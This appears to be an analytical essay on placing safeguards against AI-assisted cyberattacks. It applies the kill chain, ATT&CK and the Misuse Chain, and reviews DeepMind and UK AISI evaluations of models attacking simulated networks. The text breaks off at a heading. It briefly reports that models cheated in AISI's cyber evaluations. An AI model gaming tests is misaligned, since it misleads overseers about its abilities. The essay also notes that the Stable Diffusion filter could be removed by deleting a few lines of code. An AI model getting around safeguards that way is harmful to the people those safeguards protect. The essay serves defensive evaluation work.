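# Using intrusion kill chains to decide where safeguards against AI misuse should go

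## Kill chains, ATT&amp;CK and four places to put a safeguard

An intrusion kill chain models a cyberattack as a sequence of stages, each of which must succeed for the attacker to reach the goal. Analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. Network defenders have since used it to sort their protections by stage, asking at each one what would reveal the attacker and what would stop the attack.

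Spies and criminals now use artificial intelligence for parts of their attacks, and somebody has to decide where safeguards should go. The company that trained an AI model can keep the model's files private, refuse some requests, or mark what the model produces. The people under attack can patch their software and check their payments. Nobody can do all of this at once, so it helps to find the stage where an attack is easiest to stop. The intrusion kill chain is a method for doing that, but it was designed to defend one company's network against patient spies, and it needs some additions to work for AI misuse.

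### Seven stages and three emails

"Kill chain" comes from American military targeting doctrine, which divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls them a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the rest. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied the idea to network intrusions, where the intruder has to work through the steps and the defender looks for one to break. They focused on advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded groups that pursue the same secrets for years. They argued that ordinary incident response fails against these groups because it begins after the break-in and treats each break-in as the result of a fixable flaw.

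Their example begins on 3 March 2009, when five people on Lockheed Martin's network received an email that appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It was about the institute's committee nominations and had a form attached as a PDF. The email was the *delivery* stage, and two stages had come before it. In *reconnaissance*, the intruder chose the five recipients, all of whom had received similar emails before, and copied a genuine form from the institute's website. In *weaponization*, the intruder packed that form into a file with a backdoor (a program that lets an outsider operate the machine) and code to exploit a flaw in Adobe's PDF software.

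If a recipient had opened the file, the flaw would have let the hidden code run, which is the *exploitation* stage. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February but did not patch it until 10 March, so even a fully updated computer was exposed. During *installation*, the code would have put the backdoor on the disk and also displayed the harmless form, so that the reader noticed nothing. In *command and control*, the backdoor would have contacted a server on the internet for instructions. The last stage is *actions on objectives*, which usually means copying documents out but can also mean lateral movement, or going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The company's defences stopped the intruder before this stage.

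The analysts took the blocked file apart anyway, which let them compare it with the next one. The next day another email came from the same sender's address, this time about a missile defence conference. It had new recipients, a new subject and a new attachment, and the sender had connected to the webmail service from a new internet address. The attached file used the same simple cipher and key, exploit code, backdoor and control server as the first. The analysts blocked the email because of the features it shared with the first one, and recorded the new features.

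On 23 March a third email arrived, with a new sender, new recipients, an empty body and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The attached PowerPoint file exploited a zero-day, a flaw that neither Microsoft nor any defender knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it on 12 May. Anyone watching for known exploits would have missed it, but the defenders stopped the attack at delivery. The sender had connected from the address the analysts had recorded on 4 March, and the file contained the same cipher (with a different key), backdoor and control server.

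Hutchins and colleagues call each of these reusable clues an *indicator*, meaning any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as an address, a file's fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour. Intruders reuse tools because building everything afresh for each attempt is expensive, so their persistence becomes a weakness against a defender who keeps good records.

The case is persuasive, but it is a single campaign that the company's own staff chose to illustrate their technique, and they give no count of undetected intrusions. The argument depends heavily on the premise that attackers need less effort to reuse methods than to develop new ones. If an AI system can easily write a new backdoor for every email, defenders have fewer repeated features to catch, and a campaign from 2009 provides no evidence either way.

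To turn the stages into a plan, Hutchins and colleagues combine them in a grid with six verbs from American military doctrine on information operations. A company can fill in the grid, given here with some of the jargon spelled out, to see where it has no safeguards.

| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | – | – | – | – |
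| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | – | – |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patch | Data execution prevention | – | – | – |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confined file area | Antivirus | – | – | – |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | – |
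| Actions on objectives | Audit log | – | – | Quality of service | Honeypot | – |

In the exploitation row, monitoring software on the computer can detect an exploit, a patch denies it by removing the flaw, and data execution prevention (a feature that refuses to run code from memory meant for data) can disrupt it once it has started. A tarpit slows, or degrades, an attack by responding slowly to the intruder's connection, and a honeypot deceives the intruder with a decoy machine that holds nothing of value. The "destroy" column is empty, presumably because a private company cannot lawfully destroy an intruder's equipment.

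Hutchins and colleagues argue that a network needs protections across the whole grid to be resilient, although people remember their paper for the sentence "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, provided defenders adapt faster than attackers do. Their second illustration follows a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery and found an unknown exploit in the file. In March the intruder repackaged the same exploit and sent it from new infrastructure. The protections that had worked in December missed it, but one later in the chain stopped it. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponization through to command and control.

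### Where the chain breaks down

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that the chain focuses on malware and has little to offer against an employee who abuses legitimate access or an intruder who logs in remotely without a malicious file. He complained that six of the seven stages concern getting in, which may take little time, while the last covers months of activity and thousands of small steps inside the network. He also thought that reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery happen where the defender cannot act. He advised defenders to assume that someone will get in and to concentrate on the seventh stage, looking for changes in how users and computers behave.

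Engel had a commercial interest here, since he founded LightCyber, a behaviour analysis company. He also overstates the point about delivery, since defenders stopped emails at that stage in March 2009. Hutchins and colleagues allow for an intruder who exploits the user instead of the software, and they mention lateral movement, though only in a sentence. But Engel's complaint about insiders seems right. An employee with a password starts at the seventh stage, so protections at the first six do nothing. Microsoft also lists insiders and malware-free attacks among the common criticisms, and notes the expectation that attackers will take the stages in order.

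That expectation has held up worst. *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Paul Pols's master's thesis at Leiden University, examines the operations of a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. His summary, *The Unified Kill Chain*, reports that his case studies falsify the assumption that attackers must pass through every phase of a fixed sequence. An attacker who skips a phase also skips whatever protection the defender put there. Pols therefore disagrees with the advice to stop attacks as early as possible. He expects better results from defending the phases that occur most often or that an attacker cannot do without.

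The three recommendations are to place safeguards early in an attack, late in it, or at points attackers have to pass through. Pols's recommendation has the strongest case for applying to AI misuse because it does not depend on the attack being an intrusion, though it does require knowing what attackers do.

### ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is the main public record of what attackers do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a research project in which one team imitated known intruders on part of MITRE's network while another tried to spot them. The two teams needed a shared vocabulary. MITRE built the first version in 2013 and released it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 headings.

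Those headings are *tactics*, the attacker's reasons for doing something, and *techniques* are the ways of doing it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an intruder who wants other people's passwords and login tokens, a tactic called credential access. One technique for it is credential dumping, which is extracting the login data that a computer keeps in storage or memory. MITRE divides this technique by the places an intruder might extract the data from, and lists published cases under each place.

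ATT&CK's tactics have no order, unlike the seven stages of the kill chain. A single intrusion may skip several tactics, and the intruder's aims change along the way. ATT&CK is also more detailed. Strom and colleagues place it in the middle of a scale, between the kill chain, which is good for understanding the overall process but poor at connecting individual actions to defences, and databases of specific software flaws. MITRE regards the kill chain and ATT&CK as complementary, and analysts often use the kill chain to tell the story of an attack and ATT&CK to describe its details.

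The catalogue keeps growing, and its headings change too. Version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. It adds an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that involve AI. In April, MITRE split the old tactic of evading defences into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's *Updates* (2026).

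Treating ATT&CK as a checklist would be a mistake. Strom and colleagues rightly call coverage of every technique unrealistic, because many entries are things that honest people do all day, such as looking up a computer's network settings to fix a bad connection or logging in with a valid account. An alarm on every instance would overwhelm the analysts. The sample is also skewed, because MITRE draws mostly on public reports, and the vast majority of the incidents that defenders discover never become public. An entry in ATT&CK is evidence that attackers have used a technique, but not of how often they try it or how often it works, which are the two numbers that anyone choosing between safeguards would most like to have.

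### Four places for a safeguard

Both the kill chain and ATT&CK describe attacks from the point of view of the people defending the network. AI adds parties outside that network, chiefly the companies that make the models. Safeguards against AI misuse can go in four places.

One place for a safeguard is the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, so a developer can guard them against theft and decline to publish them. The developer can also train the model to be bad at harmful tasks. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that nobody can undo such a release, even if severe harm follows. Safeguards in published models can also be easy to remove. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could switch off the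 safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

If the developer keeps the weights, one place for safeguards is *API access*. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells the use of it (a provider) sees every request and can refuse it, log it or ban the customer. It can also check new customers against lists of known fraudsters, and review a customer's requests over weeks, which is much more informative than judging them one at a time.

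*Content provenance* covers the marks, signed metadata and records that show where a text, picture or recording came from and whether AI made it. Provenance doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it helps others act. For example, a social network can use it to label synthetic pictures, and police can use it to find out which account produced a threat.

The rest are *downstream safeguards*, which sit outside the AI system, at the target or at a service the attacker needs. Examples are software patches, multi-factor login (asking for a code or a device as well as a password) and a bank's checks on an unusual payment. Most of the courses-of-action grid is downstream in this sense, and nothing in the grid depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the malicious email.

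### The Misuse Chain and what restrictions cost

The Misuse Chain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is broad enough to include all four places. It has three stages. First, an actor needs the capabilities for the misuse, both AI and non-AI. Then the misuse causes harm, for example when people see a fake picture. Finally, others respond. Society can therefore *modify capabilities*, *mitigate harm* or *respond*. Responses include prosecution, compensation and rules that make a third party pay. The paper's example of such a rule is the American law that lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which leaves card companies with much of the cost of fraud and a motive to prevent it.

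Weights and API access clearly belong to the capabilities stage. Provenance is harder to place, since a provider adds the mark at the start but the benefit comes later, when a platform removes the picture or a court identifies the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell call this amending the misuse, as opposed to preventing it. They class some downstream safeguards as harm mitigation, such as filtering phishing emails, and others as restrictions on capabilities, such as screening orders at a company that synthesises chemicals, although that capability has nothing to do with AI.

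In principle, they say, one should generally prefer to act late. A mail system or a police force can see what someone did with a model's output, while the provider sees a request, and the same question about breaking into a network may come from a burglar or from the person paid to test the locks. Restrictions near the start therefore catch more honest people. The authors call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it as a product of two ratios:

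$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{benefit per use}}}_{\text{Value Ratio}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ true positives}}{\%\text{ false positives}} \times \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}}_{\text{Targetedness Ratio}}$$

True positives are the misuses that a measure catches, as a share of all misuses. False positives are the legitimate uses it catches by mistake, as a share of all legitimate uses. Multiplied out, the expression is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a measure is worth having, on this count alone, when the product exceeds one. (In their prose Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, as lost use over prevented misuse. The formula, and their preference for high ratios, need the version given here.)

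As an invented example, suppose one request in a thousand is a misuse, and each misuse does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A filter that catches 26% of misuses and wrongly blocks 9% of ordinary requests has a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9. Those rates come from an early OpenAI classifier for spotting AI-written text, which the paper cites as perhaps too imprecise. The product of the two ratios is about 0.29, so the filter blocks more than three times as much benefit as harm. If each misuse does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the product is 2.9 and the same filter is worth having.

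That is the reasoning behind their first condition for restricting capabilities, that the harm from misuse is large. The other two are that measures at later stages are not effective enough and that capabilities can be restricted in a targeted way. In the shorter post they add that a restriction is most warranted when "some or all" of these hold, so the conditions are considerations to weigh and need not all be met.

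Two of their cases support opposite conclusions. In the first, from 2021, researchers changed a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, they had a list of more than 40,000 candidates. Poison could do very great harm and is hard to defend against once it exists, so Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such programs only through an API, with a filter and a log. But the researchers had built theirs from public data and software, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more.

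Their other case is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim. Here they favor putting the safeguard at the target. A provider cannot easily tell a fraudulent email from a marketing one, whereas a mail system can detect that the sender's address is a near copy of one in the recipient's contact list, whoever or whatever wrote the text. They were writing in 2023, when attackers mostly asked models for text and code. A provider whose model carries out a long series of steps for one customer has more evidence than the wording of an email, which weakens their argument about providers but not their point about mail systems.

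### The arithmetic of a chain

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff puts a price on a safeguard. The kill chain should help with the other half, how many attacks the safeguard prevents, and for that the stages need numbers. Let $N$ be the number of attempts, and let $p_1$ to $p_k$ be the success rates of the $k$ stages, each counted only over the attacks that reach that stage. (What remains, one minus the success rate, is the stage's interruption rate.) Then

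$$\text{expected successes} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

If any rate is zero, the whole product is zero, so one mitigation does break the chain if it brings a stage's rate to zero. Real safeguards seldom do more than lower a rate. Halving any one rate halves the total, whether the stage comes early or late and whether its rate is high or low, so the chain alone can't show the best place for a safeguard. Google DeepMind's researchers look for bottlenecks, the stages that are difficult for the attacker or take a lot of resources, but the formula doesn't include difficulty or resources.

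In an invented example, a gang sends 1,000 fraudulent emails to steal company data. Each email reaches the inbox with probability 0.9, and the recipient then falls for it with probability 0.5. The gang then establishes itself on the machine with probability 0.8, moves laterally to other machines with probability 0.4, and gets the data out with probability 0.7. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1008, or about 101 expected successes from the 1,000 emails.

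Then the gang starts using AI. It sends three times as many emails, and a model that is good at navigating networks doubles the rate for lateral movement to 0.8. An AI provider can block the gang on its own service, which covers 60% of the attempts, but half of the blocked attempts go ahead with another equally good model. Alternatively, the targets can install better mail filters, which halve the share of emails that reach the inbox.

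| Situation (all figures invented) | Attempts | Success per attempt | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.1008 | 101 |
| With AI, no new safeguard | 3,000 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.2016 | 605 |
| Provider's block | 2,100 | 0.2016 | 423 |
| Targets' mail filters | 3,000 | 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1008 | 302 |
| Both | 2,100 | 0.1008 | 212 |

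AI helped the gang most with lateral movement, but the better of the two remedies is at the inbox, where AI only increased the volume of email. The best place to stop an attack may therefore not be where AI helps the attacker. However, the ranking depends entirely on the assumptions, and small changes to them could reverse it.

Displacement, the attacker's move to another model, method or victim after a block, matters most. The provider's block removes a share of attacks equal to its coverage times the fraction of blocked attempts that are not displaced, which is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The mail filters remove 50%. The provider's block would remove more than the filters if fewer than one in six of the blocked attempts found another model. It could also do better if the alternative model were poor. Suppose the displaced part of the gang has to work as it did before AI, with a third of the volume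 and the old rate for lateral movement. The total after the block is then about 272, compared with 302 for the filters. A provider's block is therefore more useful the further its model is ahead of the attacker's best alternative.

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, a study of attacks on ships' navigation systems, reaches a similar conclusion from the attacker's side. At each stage, the attacker needs every resource on a list, but can choose among alternatives for each one. A defender can therefore stop the attack by making a single resource too expensive, but only if every alternative for it is also closed off. Some of the security professionals who tried the method objected that many resources can't be put out of reach.

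Safeguards at the targets can also displace attacks. A provider can act with a single decision, but protecting the targets may require thousands of organisations to act. If only half of them install the mail filter and the gang keeps picking victims at random, the total falls to about 454, which is higher than with the provider's block. If the gang learns to avoid the protected half, the filters shift the thefts to the other half without reducing the total.

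A safeguard's effect also depends on how many attacks pass through the protected stage, which is Pols's point. If only 40% of attacks use a stage, halving its success rate takes 20% off the total. The attacks that get through may also differ from the typical attack. Suppose that half of the 1,000 emails in the example before AI came from experts, whose delivered emails lead to stolen data 20% of the time, and half from beginners, who manage 2.4%. The total is again 101. If a filter halves deliveries by stopping all of the beginners' emails and none of the experts', the total drops to 90 rather than 50. The formula still holds, but the later rates have gone up because the remaining attackers are better.

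Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, an email that reaches the inbox 45% of the time will get through at least once in three tries about 83% of the time, and AI reduces the effort each try takes. Hutchins and colleagues believed that repetition helps the defender, because every further attempt reveals more indicators. Which side benefits depends on whether the defender learns between attempts. Repetition helps the attacker when each email goes to a different small firm, but it helps the defender when one team sees every attempt and keeps records, as Lockheed Martin's did in 2009. A large AI provider may be in a similar position, since it can see one gang's requests about many different victims.

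Bans also affect customers who were never attacking anyone. If the provider has ten million customers and wrongly bans one in a thousand, it shuts out 10,000 of them to disrupt 1,800 attempts, half of which move elsewhere. A mail filter also makes mistakes, but they affect the organisation that chose it, which can release the message from quarantine. On the other hand, stopping an attack late leaves an intruder inside the network even if no data is stolen, and a count of completed thefts leaves out that harm.

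Finally, a second safeguard helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses. Suppose a provider's filter and a company's mail filter each miss one malicious email in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If both filters judge by the wording of the message, wording that fools one will tend to fool the other, and as many as one in ten can get past both. By 23 March 2009 Lockheed Martin's intruder had changed the sender, the subject, the recipients and the exploit, so all protections that relied on recognizing those would have failed together. The email could still be identified by the address the sender had connected from, and by a cipher, a backdoor and a server that the intruder had not replaced.

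## Google DeepMind's search for the bottleneck stages of AI-assisted attacks

The formula for a chain of stages leaves out how hard each stage is for the attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) expressed that difficulty in dollars and then tested how much an AI model could reduce it. They work at Google DeepMind, which trains Google's Gemini models, and wanted to tell defenders where to invest.

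### Why falling costs are the danger

Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about can take an expert months, and turning it into a working attack takes longer still. This has limited the most elaborate attacks to well-resourced groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the stages that used to demand the most. Even an AI that can do only what a good human hacker can would add to the danger if it let many more people carry out the whole attack. In the formula for expected successes, that raises $N$, the number of attempts, even if every success rate stays the same.

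By the same reasoning, making a cheap stage cheaper matters little. If a stage takes 3% of the attacker's budget, an AI system that does it for free saves the attacker 3%.

To follow attackers' costs over time, Google DeepMind's researchers propose a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that can be priced again whenever a better model appears. The idea comes from the measurement of inflation, where a statistics office repeatedly prices the same basket of goods. Researchers would choose the attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, test a model on those bottlenecks, and turn the results into a *cost differential score*, which expresses how far the model could lower the attacker's costs. A high score at some stage would be a reason for defenders to strengthen it.

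### Seven attack types and thirteen old cases

The basket came mainly from a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group collected from over 20 countries. The attempts cover every stage of the chain. For example, attackers asked for help researching published flaws and a target organisation's staff (reconnaissance), adding encryption to malware (weaponization), writing more persuasive fraudulent business emails (delivery), and picking out the sensitive documents in a large store of files (actions on objectives).

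From these and other incident records the researchers chose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, or flooding a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which passes hidden database commands through a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other people's browsers to run

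The researchers favoured attacks that are common, that do serious damage and that AI is likely to help with. Because of the last criterion, their selection can show which stages AI helps with most, but not how much it helps attackers in general. Google also misses attackers who used another company's model and whom its own investigators didn't detect.

Rodriguez and colleagues listed the hurdles for each attack type using incident records from Mandiant, Google's breach investigation business. Then they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of thirteen famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Each expert took two cases and estimated, stage by stage, the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. A second expert checked each case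 or estimated it independently. The researchers valued labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's cost.

| Stage | Cases (of 13) where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
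| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

SolarWinds accounts for most of the $525,000 average cost of actions on objectives. Without that attack, the average drops to $16,500, and weaponization costs far more, at about five months of an expert's pay.

The ranking is believable, but the dollar figures are rough. All thirteen attacks were spectacular and nearly all succeeded, so the prices leave out the cost of failed attempts. Someone repeating an attack also already knows which way in works. The sample excludes ordinary fraud, which is most of what AI-assisted criminals do.

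Using the ranking to place safeguards has a more serious problem. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a stage with significant hurdles for the attacker, which gives the defender a better opportunity to disrupt the attack. But a stage can be expensive for the attacker and still be out of the defender's reach. Weaponization happens on the attacker's own machines, where the defender cannot act, as Engel complained of the original kill chain. An AI provider can act there if the attacker builds the weapon with the provider's model. So the experts' cost estimates are probably more useful to companies that run models than to people who defend networks, although the framework addresses its advice on priorities mainly to defenders.

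### Fifty challenges

The researchers then tested a model on skills that the bottlenecks require. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, the flag) from Pattern Labs, a security testing company. Pattern Labs had never published the challenges, which lowered the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. Some challenges required finding and exploiting a flaw in a single service or machine, others evading detection software, and others reaching a goal across a small simulated network.

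The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ran with scaffolding (code and tools that let a model carry out many steps without a person directing each one) and could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate by skill was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% for malware development, about 11% for reconnaissance and 6.25% for vulnerability exploitation.

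The model often failed for mundane reasons, such as getting command syntax wrong, inventing parameters, or repeatedly trying small variations on a standard approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI of the time mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, extended the conclusion to present-day models in general, but results from one lightweight model are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

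These scores are too old to show what AI can do now. The reasoning from the scores to the advice is still worth checking, because other people will apply it to newer scores.

### From scores to advice

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the model did best at avoiding detection and keeping access, skills that matter mostly in the installation and command-and-control stages. They infer that AI could help attackers stay hidden, and that testers and defenders should give these neglected skills more attention.

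These percentages come from small samples. If each challenge counts once and under one skill, only one set of counts fits the four percentages and the totals of 50 challenges and 11 solutions: 6 of 15 for operational security, 3 of 10 for malware, 1 of 9 for reconnaissance and 1 of 16 for exploitation. One more solved puzzle would have doubled the reconnaissance score. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate for malware could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the scores don't show that the model was better at malware development than at reconnaissance. The gap between operational security and exploitation is less likely to be chance, which would produce one that large only about 4% of the time. But that gap may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles rather than the model's ability at each skill. The researchers suggest that the model may have done better at evasion because those puzzles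 depend less on long runs of perfect syntax.

The limit of 30 commands pushes in the same direction. It penalises any task that takes many attempts, and exploitation is mostly attempts.

The researchers' greater concern about operational security also conflicts with their own cost estimates. Installation and command and control made up the smallest shares of an attack's cost, at 3.2% and 6.4%. If AI cut the cost of both by 90%, an average attack would get about 9% cheaper. The same cut to weaponization would save about 32%. On the cost collapse argument, the 30% score on malware development should have worried the researchers more than the 40% score on operational security.

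Rodriguez and colleagues could reply that counting the working days a stage takes leaves out the risk of getting caught there. Their analysis of Mandiant's records does list evading detection, keeping access and hiding the control channel among the hurdles for malware. Some of the work of evasion may also be counted under weaponization, because attackers build the stealth into the malware before they send it. If so, the division of work by stage is misleading, but the advice may be sound. Readers can't settle this from the framework, because Rodriguez and colleagues never publish a cost differential in dollars or percentages. They give a heat map of potential savings, with attack types down the side and stages along the top, and a reader can't tell whether its colours come more from the 11 solved puzzles or from the ten experts.

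Google DeepMind's proposal to keep re-estimating the costs in its basket of attacks still holds despite these problems. If AI cuts the cost of weaponization by 90%, weaponization falls to about 5% of the remaining total and reconnaissance rises to 28%, so the bottleneck moves even though reconnaissance itself hasn't changed. Advice based on the previous year's bottleneck would then protect the wrong stage.

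### From thirty commands to whole networks

The bottleneck moved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had come to doubt that isolated puzzles were informative enough. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these capture-the-flag tasks are unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack from start to finish.

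One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. A model limited to 30 commands could not finish, assuming each step needs at least one. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt and found that models kept making more progress with more tokens, up to that limit. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary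 office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. A later version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

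Such jumps can look sudden because small gains at each step compound over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing 3 attempts in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing 6 in 10 would require about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of complete attacks, so part of the obstacle was the length of the chain, and no single stage was the bottleneck.

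Both successes came on a weak network with a route that the institute had planted for models to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run that finished. The range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

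| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, though it is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Both Astra models can do the task, so success rate no longer separates them in this test. Cost, the measure Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed, still does, because it fell by more than 60% from one model to the next.

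The median cost of a whole attack by GPT-6.2 Astra is $168, about a fiftieth of the Google experts' estimate for installation alone, the cheapest stage in their thirteen cases. The comparison is loose because the experts priced attacks on the scale of SolarWinds, and the $168 covers the model's usage but not the work of setting it up. Still, the gap is wide enough to remain even if these differences change the figures considerably.

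Exploitation, Gemini's worst skill in 2025, has changed most. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, found something similar. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 17% of the hard ones and GPT-6 Astra at 39%, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. On short tasks in exploitation, evasion and network attack, roughly the same three kinds Rodriguez and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once.

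These tests were easier than a real attack in a few ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not apply to the versions OpenAI sells to the public. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords, but the test effectively began after the break-in. The results therefore apply much more to the stages from the first foothold onwards than to delivery. The next version of the range will have separate starting points outside and inside the network. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a solved challenge sometimes reflects a shortcut rather than the skill being tested.

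Attackers' methods in the field have changed less. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a sharp increase since September in attacks that use AI agents. The agency said that AI was cutting attackers' costs and increasing their speed, scale and persistence, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". This fits the cost collapse argument well. Attackers don't need original research while old flaws remain open, and for now an agent's low cost seems to matter more than exceptional ability.

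### Nobody on watch

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. In April, AISI had acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Eight months later, no one was monitoring its hardest range. Neither DeepMind's challenges nor AISI's published ranges tested a model against people who investigate alerts and cut off the attacker.

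So these tests don't show whether the models would go unnoticed, keep their access once a defender started closing accounts, or do real damage on a live network. Attackers need those skills in the later stages, where Rodriguez and colleagues thought AI would help them most.

The omission could matter a great deal, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 5% chance of noticing and ejecting the intruder at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Only 19% of attacks would then reach the end ($0.95^{32}$). If the chance were 1% per step, 72% would.

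Real alarms overlap in what they catch, as filters do, so more intruders than that would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and an attack that short could start after the staff go home and finish before they return.

The lack of defenders can bias the tests in either direction. Because the models aren't penalised for noise, their behaviour in these ranges is poor evidence of how stealthy they could be on request. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant less to navigate but also fewer ways in. Thesis9 quotes the institute's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That is fair as a statement about skill, but the result could greatly overestimate how often a real attack would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

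### Stages in company policy

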